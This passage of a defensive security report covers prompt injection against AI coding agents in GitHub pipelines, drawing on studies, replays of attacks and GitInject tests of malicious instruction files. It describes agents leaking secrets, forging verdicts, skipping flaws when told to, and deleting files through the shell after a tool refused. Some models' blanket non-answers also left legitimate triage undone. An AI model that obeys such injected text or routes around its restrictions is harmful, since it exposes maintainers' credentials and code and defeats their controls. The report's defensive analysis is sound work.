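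These counts rest mostly on reasoning. Roy made 60 judgments, assessing four mechanisms for each of 15 routes (the fourth mechanism was a written instruction to the agent). Four judgments came directly from the rules in his configuration and five from the vendor's documentation. He inferred 21 from those sources and from how shells work, and the other 30 were the same for every route. In a test with decoy files, he saw the controls block two routes, but he didn't test the other 13. Nobody else checked his classification.

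The classification in the table shows fairly well that two sensible controls can overlap very little. It doesn't mean that a third of attacks would get through, because each route represents a whole class of methods and other teams will have different rules.

Adding more rules didn't solve the problem either. In five weeks, Roy's list of forbidden operations grew from 14 rules to 586, and the number of commands it named rose from 10 to 145. The last revision only corrected the rules for fifteen commands already on the list, which had been blocked for a protected folder but not for an individual protected file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files, which prevents that particular mistake.

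Other people's lists have similar weaknesses. ShellSieve, a study included in Rashidi's survey, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. The study ran the bypasses in a sandbox, so it is stronger evidence than Roy's classification on this narrower question.

#### What happens in practice

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness without demonstrated harm.

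In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in tools. The researchers call this a shell loophole. For instance, an agent that couldn't delete a file with its own tool deleted it with a shell command. Another 52 reports involved filters that checked the text of a command but not its effect.

The researchers counted 41 sandbox misfits, where the sandbox blocked legitimate work or left valuable files accessible inside it. Some sandboxes stopped test suites and builds, and the harness then offered to run the command again without protection. After enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off. The categories overlap, so adding the counts would count some reports twice.

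Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection. Most of the others were ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. The review is therefore good evidence that gaps between tools cause harm, but weak evidence about how often attackers use them. People tend to publish dramatic failures, and a popular product will attract more reports, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is safer.

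The reports suggest that an agent can find a gap without an attacker's help. If the file tool refuses a request, a model trying to finish its task may try the shell instead.

### A matrix of tools and boundaries

An audit can reveal these gaps with a table that lists every tool against everything it might reach. Each cell names the boundary that would block that access. The name has to be specific, because a product may be called "sandboxed" when only one of its tools is.

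The rows should include every process that handles the agent's requests or the project's files. These are the shell, the built-in tools, MCP servers, hooks, plugins and the harness while it starts. Sub-agents need checking too, since Li and colleagues found that they inherit their parent's permissions.

The columns cover secrets, files and the network. A real audit should name the objects in each one, such as the publishing token or the folder of customer data. The files should include the harness's settings and saved sessions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user when they resumed the session, so someone who can write to that file can forge the user's messages.

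In this made-up example, an agent reviews pull requests. Its maintainers have sandboxed the shell and removed secrets from its environment. Permission rules limit the file reader to the project and the web tool to a few sites. A local MCP server posts the finished review using its own repository token, and a hook records each tool call. No boundary surrounds the agent as a whole.

| Tool or process | Secrets | Files outside the project | Network |
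|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Sandbox, with secrets removed | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| File reader | Permission rules | Permission rules | No direct access |
| Web tool | No direct access | No direct access | Permission rules |
| Local MCP server | None; holds a token | None | None |
| Hook | None | None | None |
| Harness during startup | Folder trust setting | Folder trust setting | Folder trust setting |

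Reading down a column gives a better picture than the reassuring first row alone, because a secret is only as safe as the weakest way of reaching it. In this example, the sandbox protects the repository token from the shell, but nothing outside the MCP server limits what the server does with the token.

A tool marked "None" doesn't always have to be removed. If the MCP server can only post a comment on the current pull request, its own code limits it, and the maintainer can inspect that code and record the limit in the cell. The hook may be harmless if it runs a fixed script that outsiders can't change, but it is more worrying if it passes text from the agent to another program.

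Tools also need checking in combination. The file reader has no direct access to the network, but whatever it reads enters the model's context. The model can then put the text in a web request or a review comment. An auditor who finds a weak cell under "Secrets" should assume that the data can leave through any tool with a weak cell under "Network".

Warnings in the prompt, a model's refusals and scanners for known kinds of key don't belong in the matrix, because none of them limits what a tool can reach. Li and colleagues found that a second AI model that approves tool calls is also a poor boundary if it relies on text the agent controls.

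It helps to record the evidence for each cell, as Roy did, because a tested boundary deserves more confidence than a documented one, and an assumed one deserves the least. Maintainers should also record the version, since a product update can change where a tool runs. Avoiding the flaws in this section requires at least version 2.1.163 of Claude Code, 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 of its GitHub action.

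### One boundary around the whole agent

A team can avoid much of this checking by putting the entire agent inside one boundary. Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands covers only those commands, while a container or virtual machine can hold all of Claude Code. Users can also run the whole Claude Code process inside Anthropic's sandbox software, which puts the built-in tools, hooks and local MCP servers behind the same boundary.

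The main advantage is that a forgotten tool is confined by default. Neither the file reader nor a hook that somebody adds next month can open a folder outside the boundary. If the team starts the boundary separately, before the harness, it should also contain an attack like the one on Gemini CLI's settings. A sandbox launched by the harness starts too late to do this.

In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to skip permission prompts only inside a container or virtual machine where Claude Code can't cause damage.

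#### What the boundary leaves exposed

An outer boundary doesn't protect anything the team puts inside it. Microsoft's test agent was probably inside a virtual machine, but it could still read the API key because the key was in there too. A container left all fifteen of Roy's routes open for the same reason. Li and colleagues point out more generally that confining an agent doesn't protect its parts from each other.

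The boundary also has to allow everything that any tool legitimately needs. If one MCP server has to reach GitHub, the boundary must permit traffic to GitHub, and without further checks every other tool can reach it too. Per-tool rules are more precise because they can allow the MCP server to reach GitHub while blocking the shell.

The container itself can also fail. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many containers depend on, which let a specially made container reach the host's files. He also cites the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench, in which capable AI models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers. Because the weaknesses were deliberate, this result doesn't show that a well-configured container is easy to escape, but it is still a reason to install security updates and avoid giving the container extra privileges.

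#### What it costs

The biggest drawback of confinement is probably that it blocks some legitimate work. A build may need a package from a folder outside the project, or a test may need the graphics processor. Zhong and colleagues note that changing which folders the agent can reach with Docker or Bubblewrap means recreating the container or sandbox. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, lets a running process add restrictions but not remove them. Someone therefore has to predict what the agent will need, or restart it when the prediction is wrong.

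Per-tool checks interrupt work too. Over seven weeks, Roy's permission rules refused 64 commands. In 54 cases the agent had combined several commands in one line, and the rules refused the whole line because of one command. Only four refusals were mainly about a protected file, though his sorting method may have undercounted these.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the check into the filesystem, where it applies to a file whichever command tries to open it. Their system, YoloFS, asks the user about unexpected access while the agent is running and holds back changes until the user approves them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and they interrupted the user less. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The developers ran these tests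 themselves. YoloFS doesn't control network access, so it would cover only part of the matrix.

Sometimes it is better to move a sensitive operation outside the agent's boundary. Roy considers putting his protected files under a separate user account, where a trusted program would build the code and return only the result. The agent could request a build but couldn't change how it worked. However, error messages often include the line that caused the problem, so returning them can reveal some of the protected code. If the program returns only "failed", the agent can't easily fix its mistake.

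Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that researchers almost never compared isolation with access control on the same benchmark, so there is little evidence about which of these designs performs better. A team has to decide based on its own matrix and how predictable the agent's work is.

A strict outer boundary suits an agent that labels issues. The agent needs very little beyond the issue text and a connection to the model, so the boundary should rarely block its work. A developer's general-purpose agent is harder to enclose because its needs change with each task. The team may have to give that agent a wider outer boundary and use permission rules for the files and services inside it.

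## Deciding what to filter and how far to trust the model

Even a well-confined agent can do some harm with the access it keeps, such as applying a label at a stranger's request. Maintainers can reduce this risk by changing which text reaches the model, or they can leave the text alone and rely on the model to ignore bad instructions. The second option requires no setup, so it helps to know how well current models resist such instructions.

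### Replaying the 43 attacks

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from their census against five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In each run, the model received the item's title and raw text, along with a short system prompt suited to the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The model had tools to run shell commands, read files, add labels and post comments. The tools were mocks, so the researchers could record what the model tried to do without executing it. They ran each model on every item twice, once as posted and once with the HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs.

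An AI judge classified the responses, and the researchers checked each one it marked as compliant. They counted a response as compliant only if the model carried out the injected action on the raw item but not on the stripped one. Without this rule, ordinary steps such as listing a directory would sometimes have counted as compliance.

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer after stripping |
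|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight attacks, one only partly. In one of the codex issues, it contacted the attacker's server and printed environment variables. In four other cases, it applied the labels the attacker wanted. Four of eight attempts to forge a verdict worked, as did four of 19 attempts to steal secrets.

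Luna was acting as a triage agent in seven of its eight failures. Triage agents run on every new issue, so projects are most likely to choose a cheap, fast model for this role. The overall figure of 19 per cent may understate Luna's failure rate, since eleven of the 43 attacks were the same bait issue and Luna followed none of those. Without them the rate is 25 per cent.

The other four models followed none of the 43 attacks, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that followed 5 per cent of such attacks would still have about a one-in-nine chance of following none of the 43. An attacker can also make several attempts by filing more than one issue.

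Sonnet and Opus often returned no answer. This blocks the attack but leaves the issue unlabeled or the pull request unreviewed. An outsider could exploit this to prevent an automated check. Some refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

Other models did the legitimate task and ignored the hidden instruction. Sonnet and Haiku often mentioned it, but Terra did so only three times. A maintainer who relied on Terra's warnings would have missed most of the attempts.

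No model followed an attack after the HTML comments were removed. The design made this almost certain, because the census covered only HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so removing them removed every injected instruction in the set. The counting rule also excluded any action that a model repeated on the stripped version. The result confirms that the hidden text caused Luna's actions, but it can't show what share of all attacks a comment filter would stop.

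### Why commercial agents still failed

Aikido, Guan and Khan had all got commercial agents to follow instructions in a stranger's text, and Microsoft's researchers had extracted a key from Claude Code. They were all testing something different from the replay, so their results are compatible with it.

They wrote their instructions for one particular workflow, and some of them practised on a copy of it with their own credentials. Most of the people behind the 43 attacks prepared less carefully, and only nine attacks named the target's own tools or output fields. The replay also recorded only one response per attack, so the researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step.

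The software also differed. The demonstrations ran on older models in real harnesses between late 2025 and spring 2026. In the replay, the researchers used their own prompts, which may have lacked weaknesses or defences that the real ones had. They tested no Google model, although four of the 43 attacks were in the Gemini CLI repository.

The replay is therefore better evidence about the attacks people currently post, while the demonstrations better show what a determined attacker can achieve. Neither gives a failure rate for a particular project's agent. A vendor's published resistance score for a model has the same limitation if it comes from the vendor's own harness and choice of attacks.

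### Stripping all hidden text

The simplest filter deletes HTML comments, and perhaps invisible characters, before the harness builds the prompt. It doesn't need an AI model, and it works regardless of the attack's wording or language.

Nakibly and Babo found one platform that does this, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Anthropic's Claude Code action also removes HTML comments, along with invisible characters, alternative text for images and hidden HTML attributes. Neither filter affects an instruction in a visible title, where Guan put the one he wrote for Claude.

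Even if a vendor says it strips comments, some routes may lack the filter. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) notes that GitHub was already removing comments from issues before passing them to Copilot in August 2025. Yet Guan's attack on Copilot, published the following April, used an HTML comment. This makes it less likely that GitHub added the filter only after his test. The filter may have missed the route he used, or GitHub may have changed it in the meantime. Users can test whether a given agent receives comments by putting a harmless marker word in one.

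But stripping also removes a project's own markers, reviewer settings and defensive notes, usually without an error message. Two agents may take the same task because neither sees the other's claim, or a reviewer that should write in Japanese may switch to English. A careless filter can also damage a bug report by deleting an HTML comment that was visible to readers in a code example.

If the filter misses an attack, the maintainers get no warning. They may notice only when the agent does something odd.

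### Filtering by author

Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text that outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. Ordinary code can do this using GitHub's author labels.

This would have worked well against most of the attacks in the census. Thirty of the 43 came from accounts other than the repository owner's. Of those accounts, 29 had no association with the project, and the other has since disappeared.

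The remaining thirteen, including the eleven bait issues, came from the repository owner's account. A filter based on GitHub's labels would have kept these, because owners rank as trusted in their own repositories. An agent that works on other people's projects therefore needs a list of trusted accounts chosen by its operator.

Filtering by these labels can also be too strict. In the census, 299 of the 1,519 coordination findings came from project leads whom GitHub listed only as contributors, so a filter that accepted only owners, members and collaborators would have deleted them. It would also have deleted the project's template text from outsiders' pull requests. To keep this text, the filter needs a list of trusted accounts and exact copies of the project's templates.

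#### Removing whole items

GitHub has built a stricter author filter into GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents in a pipeline. The filter removes the entire issue, pull request or comment, so it also works against attacks in visible text.

According to GitHub's documentation on integrity filtering, a gateway assigns each item a trust level before the agent receives it. Merged changes rank highest, followed by items from owners, members and collaborators, then items from other contributors, and finally everything else. The gateway drops and logs anything below the level the maintainer has chosen. By default, it admits only the top two levels in public repositories and filters nothing in private ones.

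GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why to filter text by its author's relationship to the project. That relationship is harder to fake than content, while a filter that looks for bad content needs constant adjustment because attackers can reword an instruction or spread it over several fields.

But a triage agent has to read what strangers write. For such agents, GitHub Next suggests a lower level that would admit contributors but exclude unknown accounts. Many people who report a bug have never contributed to the project, so the agent would probably miss much of what it is supposed to sort. Maintainers can also admit everything, in which case GitHub's documentation advises them to review the agent's output before it takes effect.

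Copilot cloud agent combines these rules. According to GitHub, only people with write access can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else. A maintainer can still assign it a stranger's issue, and the comment filter is then supposed to remove the hidden part.

#### When approval goes wrong

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a maintainer can also admit a single item by adding an approval label. But a maintainer who has read only the rendered page may approve an instruction they haven't seen. The triage agent shouldn't be able to add the label.

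Approval also has to apply to a particular version of the text. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in the Claude Code action, which was supposed to ignore text added after a maintainer had authorised the job. The action took its cut-off time from a less privileged user's event instead, so the later text reached an agent with write access. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity, 7.5 out of 10. A workflow can avoid this kind of mistake by saving the text at the moment of approval and giving the agent only that copy.

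Author filters don't stop an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account. GitHub Next acknowledges that the gateway would still treat comments from that account as approved. Integrity filtering also currently covers only content from GitHub, so it wouldn't have removed the sentence that jqwik printed during a test run.

### Instructions in plain sight

Stripping hidden text removes malicious instructions only if attackers hide them. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested instructions left in plain view. To build their ReadSecBench collection, they took 500 READMEs from GitHub projects and added instructions to send private data elsewhere, worded like ordinary setup steps.

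The researchers' main target was a computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It sent the private data to their server in up to 85 per cent of trials. They counted an attack as successful only if the data left the machine, so this is stronger evidence than a model saying that it would comply.

The 85 per cent is the highest result rather than an average, and Sonnet 3.7 is an old model. In a simulation with four other models, 46 to 79 per cent of attempts succeeded, but vendors have since replaced those models too. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Opus 5.5 would fail. However, an agent installing software is still supposed to follow the README, and a hidden-text filter won't remove a malicious setup step written in visible text. An author filter helps only if it treats the project's maintainers as untrusted, since they are strangers to a visitor.

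Kao and colleagues' results give little support to one of their suggested defences, which is to let agents follow at most one level of links in documentation. Instructions one link away worked at least as often as instructions in the README, although each success rate is based on only seven trials.

The paper also describes an agent, OpenDevin, that prepared the transfer and tried to run it but failed because its container blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers call this a gap in the agent's capability rather than in its security. A defender could reasonably take the opposite view, since the model complied with the hidden instructions and the data still didn't leave.

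#### A page that asked for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a real attack that was partly visible. On a fake documentation site for a Python library, an attacker claimed that developers needed a three-dollar licence to fix an error. The attacker used CSS to move instructions for AI agents off the screen and put more instructions in metadata meant for search engines. The payment options were visible on the page because the attacker also wanted money from human developers.

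Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models. The test used no real money and had no spending limit, to measure the worst case. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro is not a small, fast model, so Luna's result in the replay doesn't show that only such models fail. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so some of these results could reflect a single unlucky run.

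A comment filter would have removed none of this text. A broader filter could have removed the hidden parts, but the agent would still have read the visible demand for payment. A spending limit of zero would have prevented the loss with all 26 models.

In a second test, Zscaler asked the models to judge a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake in one of the set-ups, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Coding agents might benefit from a similar reference, such as a list of a project's approved packages.

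### Showing hidden text to reviewers

A project can also leave hidden text in place and make it visible to people. A script could extract the text and show it beside the issue, labeled as hidden on the normal page. The project's own markers would keep working, and a maintainer about to assign an issue to Copilot would see the whole request. This doesn't protect an agent that is triggered automatically when someone opens an issue, unless the workflow waits for approval before running it.

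Reviewers can read a malicious instruction without recognising it as an attack. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people from a European university three READMEs each, with the malicious instruction in plain view. None of the participants identified it as suspicious. In about half of the reviews they reported nothing unusual, and in most of the others they objected only to grammar or awkward phrasing.

The researchers had asked for help with clarity and hadn't mentioned security, because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading. Professional reviewers looking for attacks would presumably do better, but the study didn't test any. The result is a reason not to rely much on a quick approval of a documentation change, or on a filter that lets every merged file through because somebody once reviewed it.

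Reviewers who read the same hidden template comments every day will soon stop paying attention, so the script should leave out exact copies of known text. When a reviewer misses something, the record shows only that a maintainer approved the item, so the mistake is hard to spot later.

### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

Marking untrusted text as data adds little overhead and keeps all of the text, but the protection still depends on how the model handles what is marked. An attacker may also imitate the markers to make the marked passage appear to end early. Nakibly and Babo therefore deleted any imitations from the hidden text before passing it to their classifiers.

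The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) includes a version that marks the trusted text instead. It puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only what is inside them. In one of the benchmark's published examples, GPT-4o mini, an older small model, exposed credentials after a fake audit requirement appeared in a command's output. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a planted request for remote access in a file, called it a security violation and went on writing the documentation. These are single runs with different attacks, so they don't measure how often either outcome occurs.

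When labels that show the model who wrote a passage fail, they can mislead the user as well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which Claude Code mistook an outsider's suggestion for a maintainer's. It then asked the user for permission to install a package, saying that a maintainer had suggested it. The user was supposed to catch the agent's mistake but had to rely on the agent's own explanation.

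The harness can avoid this by taking the author's name from GitHub's data and showing it in the approval dialog, outside the text the model writes. Otherwise, when marking fails, the result may look like an ordinary, well-explained request.

### Running a classifier first

A classifier reads the text before the agent does and holds back anything suspicious. Unlike a comment filter, it can in principle catch visible attacks.

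Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models on their READMEs, and the scanners did badly. One flagged every README with a malicious instruction but also 90 per cent of the harmless ones, because ordinary installation guides are full of commands and addresses. The scanner designed for prompt injection flagged 30 per cent of each group, so a README it flagged was no more likely to be malicious than one it didn't.

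The language models did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Asked simply whether a file was safe, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 each caught 90 per cent of the instructions written directly in a README and flagged no harmless files. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught none. When the instruction was in a linked file, GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 30 per cent and o3's to 10 per cent. If the classifier saw only the README, it had little evidence of the instruction, so a project should check each linked document when the agent fetches it. Every figure in the comparison is a multiple of 10 per cent, which suggests a small test.

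The census gives another reason to keep the classifier separate from the agent. Luna first screened the hidden text as a classifier, with no tools and a prompt that told it to flag anything doubtful. It flagged all 43 attacks, but later followed eight of them as an agent in the replay. Luna may have missed other attacks during screening, since the researchers could only count those it had flagged.

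Maintainers notice a classifier's false alarms because they have to review the harmless issues it flags. In the census, most alarms were false. When the classifier misses a hidden instruction, nothing alerts them. It is therefore reasonable to let a classifier send an issue to a person, but not to let its approval give an agent more access.

### A rule for choosing

How far to trust the model depends first on what the agent could do if it followed the worst instruction it might receive. Microsoft (2026) classes a workflow as high-risk if it combines strangers' text with secrets, file-reading tools or outside communication. In such a workflow, even a small failure rate may be too high. Maintainers can accept and correct an occasional mistake from an agent that can only suggest labels from a safe list.

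The author and the surface then determine which text to let through. The author is whoever controls the words, so a bot that passes on a stranger's request counts as an outsider.

| Text | Agent that can only suggest harmless labels | Agent with secrets, a shell or write access |
|---|---|---|
| Issue, pull request or comment from an outsider | Remove hidden text and pass on the rest | Hold back the whole item until a maintainer has approved that exact version, including any hidden text |
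| The project's template text in an outsider's item | Keep exact copies | Keep exact copies |
| Marker from a member or project bot | Keep it if code has checked the account | Do the same, but use a protected label or check status for approvals |
| The project's merged files, including rules files | Keep them, and review changes in raw form | Do the same, with a review aimed at security |
| Another project's README, a web page or a program's output | Pass on only what the task needs | Remove secrets and unnecessary outgoing connections first |

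Marking and classifiers can be added in any row, but they don't move an agent from the right-hand column to the left. Neither does a stronger model, though the replay is a good reason to prefer one. A cheap model may be acceptable for a job like the codex labeller if a wrong label has no further effect. If the label allows another workflow to run, the agent belongs in the right-hand column, and Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict.

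## Limiting the agent's access and testing the workflow

A model that ignored every attack in the replay may still follow a reworded one. Maintainers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow hidden instructions, and design the workflow so that it can do little damage when it does. That means removing access the agent doesn't need, then testing whether that access is gone.

### The Agents Rule of Two

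The rule that Microsoft recommends for AI workflows comes from Meta, the company behind Facebook. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three within a session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent shouldn't work without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

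Meta says its rule draws on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The rule is a little broader than the trifecta because it also covers an agent's ability to make changes. An agent that can delete files but can't send anything out doesn't complete the trifecta, but it can still do a lot of harm.

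Meta's main example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam message. The developers can let it read email only from trusted senders, run it without access to real data, or have a person check each draft. A triage agent has to read what strangers write, so its maintainers can't use the first option and have to limit the other two properties.

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because the text from the web is still in the agent's context.

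Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta therefore calls it a supplement to least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. Developers must also decide what counts as sensitive, which was the difficulty with the documentation bot.

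### Redesigning an issue labeller

A hypothetical workflow runs whenever anyone opens an issue. Its single job downloads the repository and starts a coding agent with a shell. The job holds a key for the model and a token that can change the repository, and the agent itself labels the issue. This agent has all three properties, so a hidden instruction could make it alter code or publish the key. The maintainers can fix this in five steps.

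The maintainers reduce the token's permissions by splitting the work into two jobs. The agent's job only suggests labels, and a second job applies them. GitHub lets a workflow set permissions for each job separately, and the agent's job needs at most read access to issues. It also doesn't need a copy of the repository. Skipping the download keeps the agent away from instruction files and from the token that the download step may save on the runner.

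**Removing secrets.** A job that outsiders can start should not hold publishing keys or cloud credentials. The model key is harder to remove because the agent has to call the model. A separate program, called a proxy, can hold the key and forward the agent's requests so that none of the agent's tools can read the key. If that isn't practical, Microsoft recommends using a different key for each workflow and environment, and setting up alerts for new IP addresses or sudden rises in traffic. The job also shouldn't write to any cache that a release job reads, which was the attack route Khan found at Cline.

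**The maintainers can remove the agent's tools.** The issue text is enough to choose a label, so the agent needs no shell, file reader or web access. A single request to a model would work, so the maintainers may not need a coding agent.

The agent's job should have network access only to the model provider, preferably through the proxy. GitHub can be blocked too if an earlier step supplies the issue text. This matters because several of the earlier attacks used GitHub to carry the stolen data.

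**The second job checks the model's answer with ordinary code.** It accepts only labels from a fixed list, none of which records an approval or starts another workflow. It takes the issue number from GitHub's event data rather than the model's answer, which stops attacks like the three Azure issues written to get another pull request relabeled. It handles the labels as data and never inserts them into a shell command.

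| Job | Input from outsiders | Secrets | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest labels | The issue text | None within the agent's reach | Nothing |
| Apply labels | The suggested labels | A token that can edit issues | Labels on the same issue, from a fixed list |

The second job still receives text that a stranger may have influenced, and it holds a token that it uses to label the issue. It is safe only because it contains no model and its code accepts very little input. The token also allows more than the job needs, because GitHub's permission for labelling an issue also covers commenting on it. The code that checks the list therefore deserves a careful review.

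### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows provides much of this design ready-made. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes it as built on isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. A maintainer writes the agent's task in Markdown with a block of settings, and a compiler turns this into an ordinary workflow with separate jobs. The compiler also checks the settings and pins each action to an exact version.

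According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the system first cleans the text of an incoming issue by redacting links to untrusted sites, removing terminal control codes and turning HTML tags and comments into text in parentheses. Words hidden in comments therefore still reach the model, whereas Copilot's cloud agent is supposed to strip comments.

The agent then runs in a container with read-only access by default, and a firewall limits it to an approved list of domains. GitHub says a proxy holds the tokens, so the agent never receives them and can't leak them. But any code running inside the agent's container can still send requests through the proxy, so an attacker might be able to spend the project's money without obtaining the tokens.

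The agent can't write to GitHub directly. It submits requests, and a separate job carries out the kinds that the maintainer has declared. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes settings for permitted label names and blocked patterns, and the job checks the blocked patterns first. By default, an agent can make up to five labelling requests with up to ten labels each, all for the issue that started the run. The job rejects labels that don't exist in the repository.

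Before any of this takes effect, another job checks for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this job normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, so an instruction that misleads the agent might also mislead the check. Maintainers can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners. If the check fails to run, nothing is written. If it finds a threat, the older documentation says the workflow stops, but GitHub's current home page says the result depends on whether the maintainer chose to block or review.

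#### What the settings decide

Despite their name, the "safe outputs" a maintainer can declare include quite dangerous actions, such as merging a pull request, starting another workflow or approving a workflow run that is waiting for permission. A labelling workflow should declare only label outputs. If the settings declare no outputs, the agent can still create one issue per run unless the maintainer turns this off.

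The agent's read access needs limits too. GitHub's filter for untrusted content lets the agent read every repository its token can access unless the maintainer names particular repositories. If the agent can also comment publicly, it could copy text from a private repository into a comment. A labeller should therefore be able to read only its own repository.

GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, recommends a triage agent called Repo Assist for public projects. The guide says this agent sees all incoming content, but the guide also sets the agent's filter to exclude unknown accounts. To label every issue, a project would have to let the agent read issues from all accounts and rely on the limits on its output.

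#### The harms that remain

A hidden instruction can still make the agent apply a wrong label if that label is on the list. The security check may not catch this, since a wrong label looks much like an ordinary one. For example, labeling a serious vulnerability as a low-priority bug could delay the response. Maintainers can reduce this risk by making urgent reports visible to a person however the agent labels them.

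An outsider can also waste the project's budget. By default, GitHub stops a run after 1,000 credits, worth about $10, and skips the agent once a workflow has used 5,000 credits in 24 hours. These limits cap the bill, but someone who files enough long issues could use up the day's allowance and leave everyone else's issues unlabelled. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a limit on how often each user can start a workflow, which helps unless the attacker has many accounts.

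GitHub's documentation describes how the system should behave but gives no figures for how often attacks get past it. Maintainers have to check any custom steps they add, because the default protections may not cover them.

### Testing real workflows with GitInject

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) tested outsiders' attacks on agents in real pipelines. For each run, a program created a temporary public repository, installed a workflow, posted an issue or pull request containing an attack, and waited for GitHub to run the job. It then inspected the result and deleted the repository.

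The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, two of which used Claude Code, while the others used Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. They changed only one of the vendors' configurations, giving Gemini a different trigger so that it would receive secrets when reviewing pull requests from forks. Google documents this option with a security warning, so the Gemini results describe a riskier set-up than the default.

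Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. The attack worked in 15 of them on at least one of the models tested, and every provider's agent failed at least once. The successes included five of ten attempts to steal credentials, five of six attempts to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, and all four attempts to run up costs. One of three attempts to discover private information also worked, when an outsider got Cline to list the owner's private repositories.

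For attacks that changed something on GitHub, the program checked the repository directly. It couldn't do this when a reviewer failed to mention a flaw, so another AI model judged those reviews and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

#### Instruction files from strangers

The most serious weakness was in how the agents loaded their instruction files. Claude Code reads a project's coding standards and other guidance from CLAUDE.md, Codex uses AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI uses GEMINI.md. A maintainer normally writes these files, but an outsider can add or change one in a pull request.

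To review the pull request, the workflow downloads the project with the proposed changes applied. The harness loads the instruction file from that copy as trusted guidance before the review begins. The agent therefore treats the outsider's instructions as if they came from the maintainers, although nobody has accepted the change. The Rules File Backdoor attack, by contrast, required the project to adopt the malicious file first.

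The researchers used such files in two attacks. In the first, the file contained instructions to find a credential on the runner and include it in the review. The second attack needed no secrets or commands. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and the file contained instructions not to comment on that kind of code because a separate team handled it. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but found it when the researchers submitted the same code without the instruction file.

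The table shows how many different attacks worked on each model, leaving out attacks meant only to run up costs. The number of attacks varies because some didn't apply to every workflow.

| Model | Attacks in issue or pull request text | Attacks in instruction files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
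| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the instruction files, and four of those seven had resisted every attack in the issue or pull request text. In one comparison, Gemini never complied with a request to reveal its API key when it was in the pull request's description, but always complied when the same request was in the instruction file.

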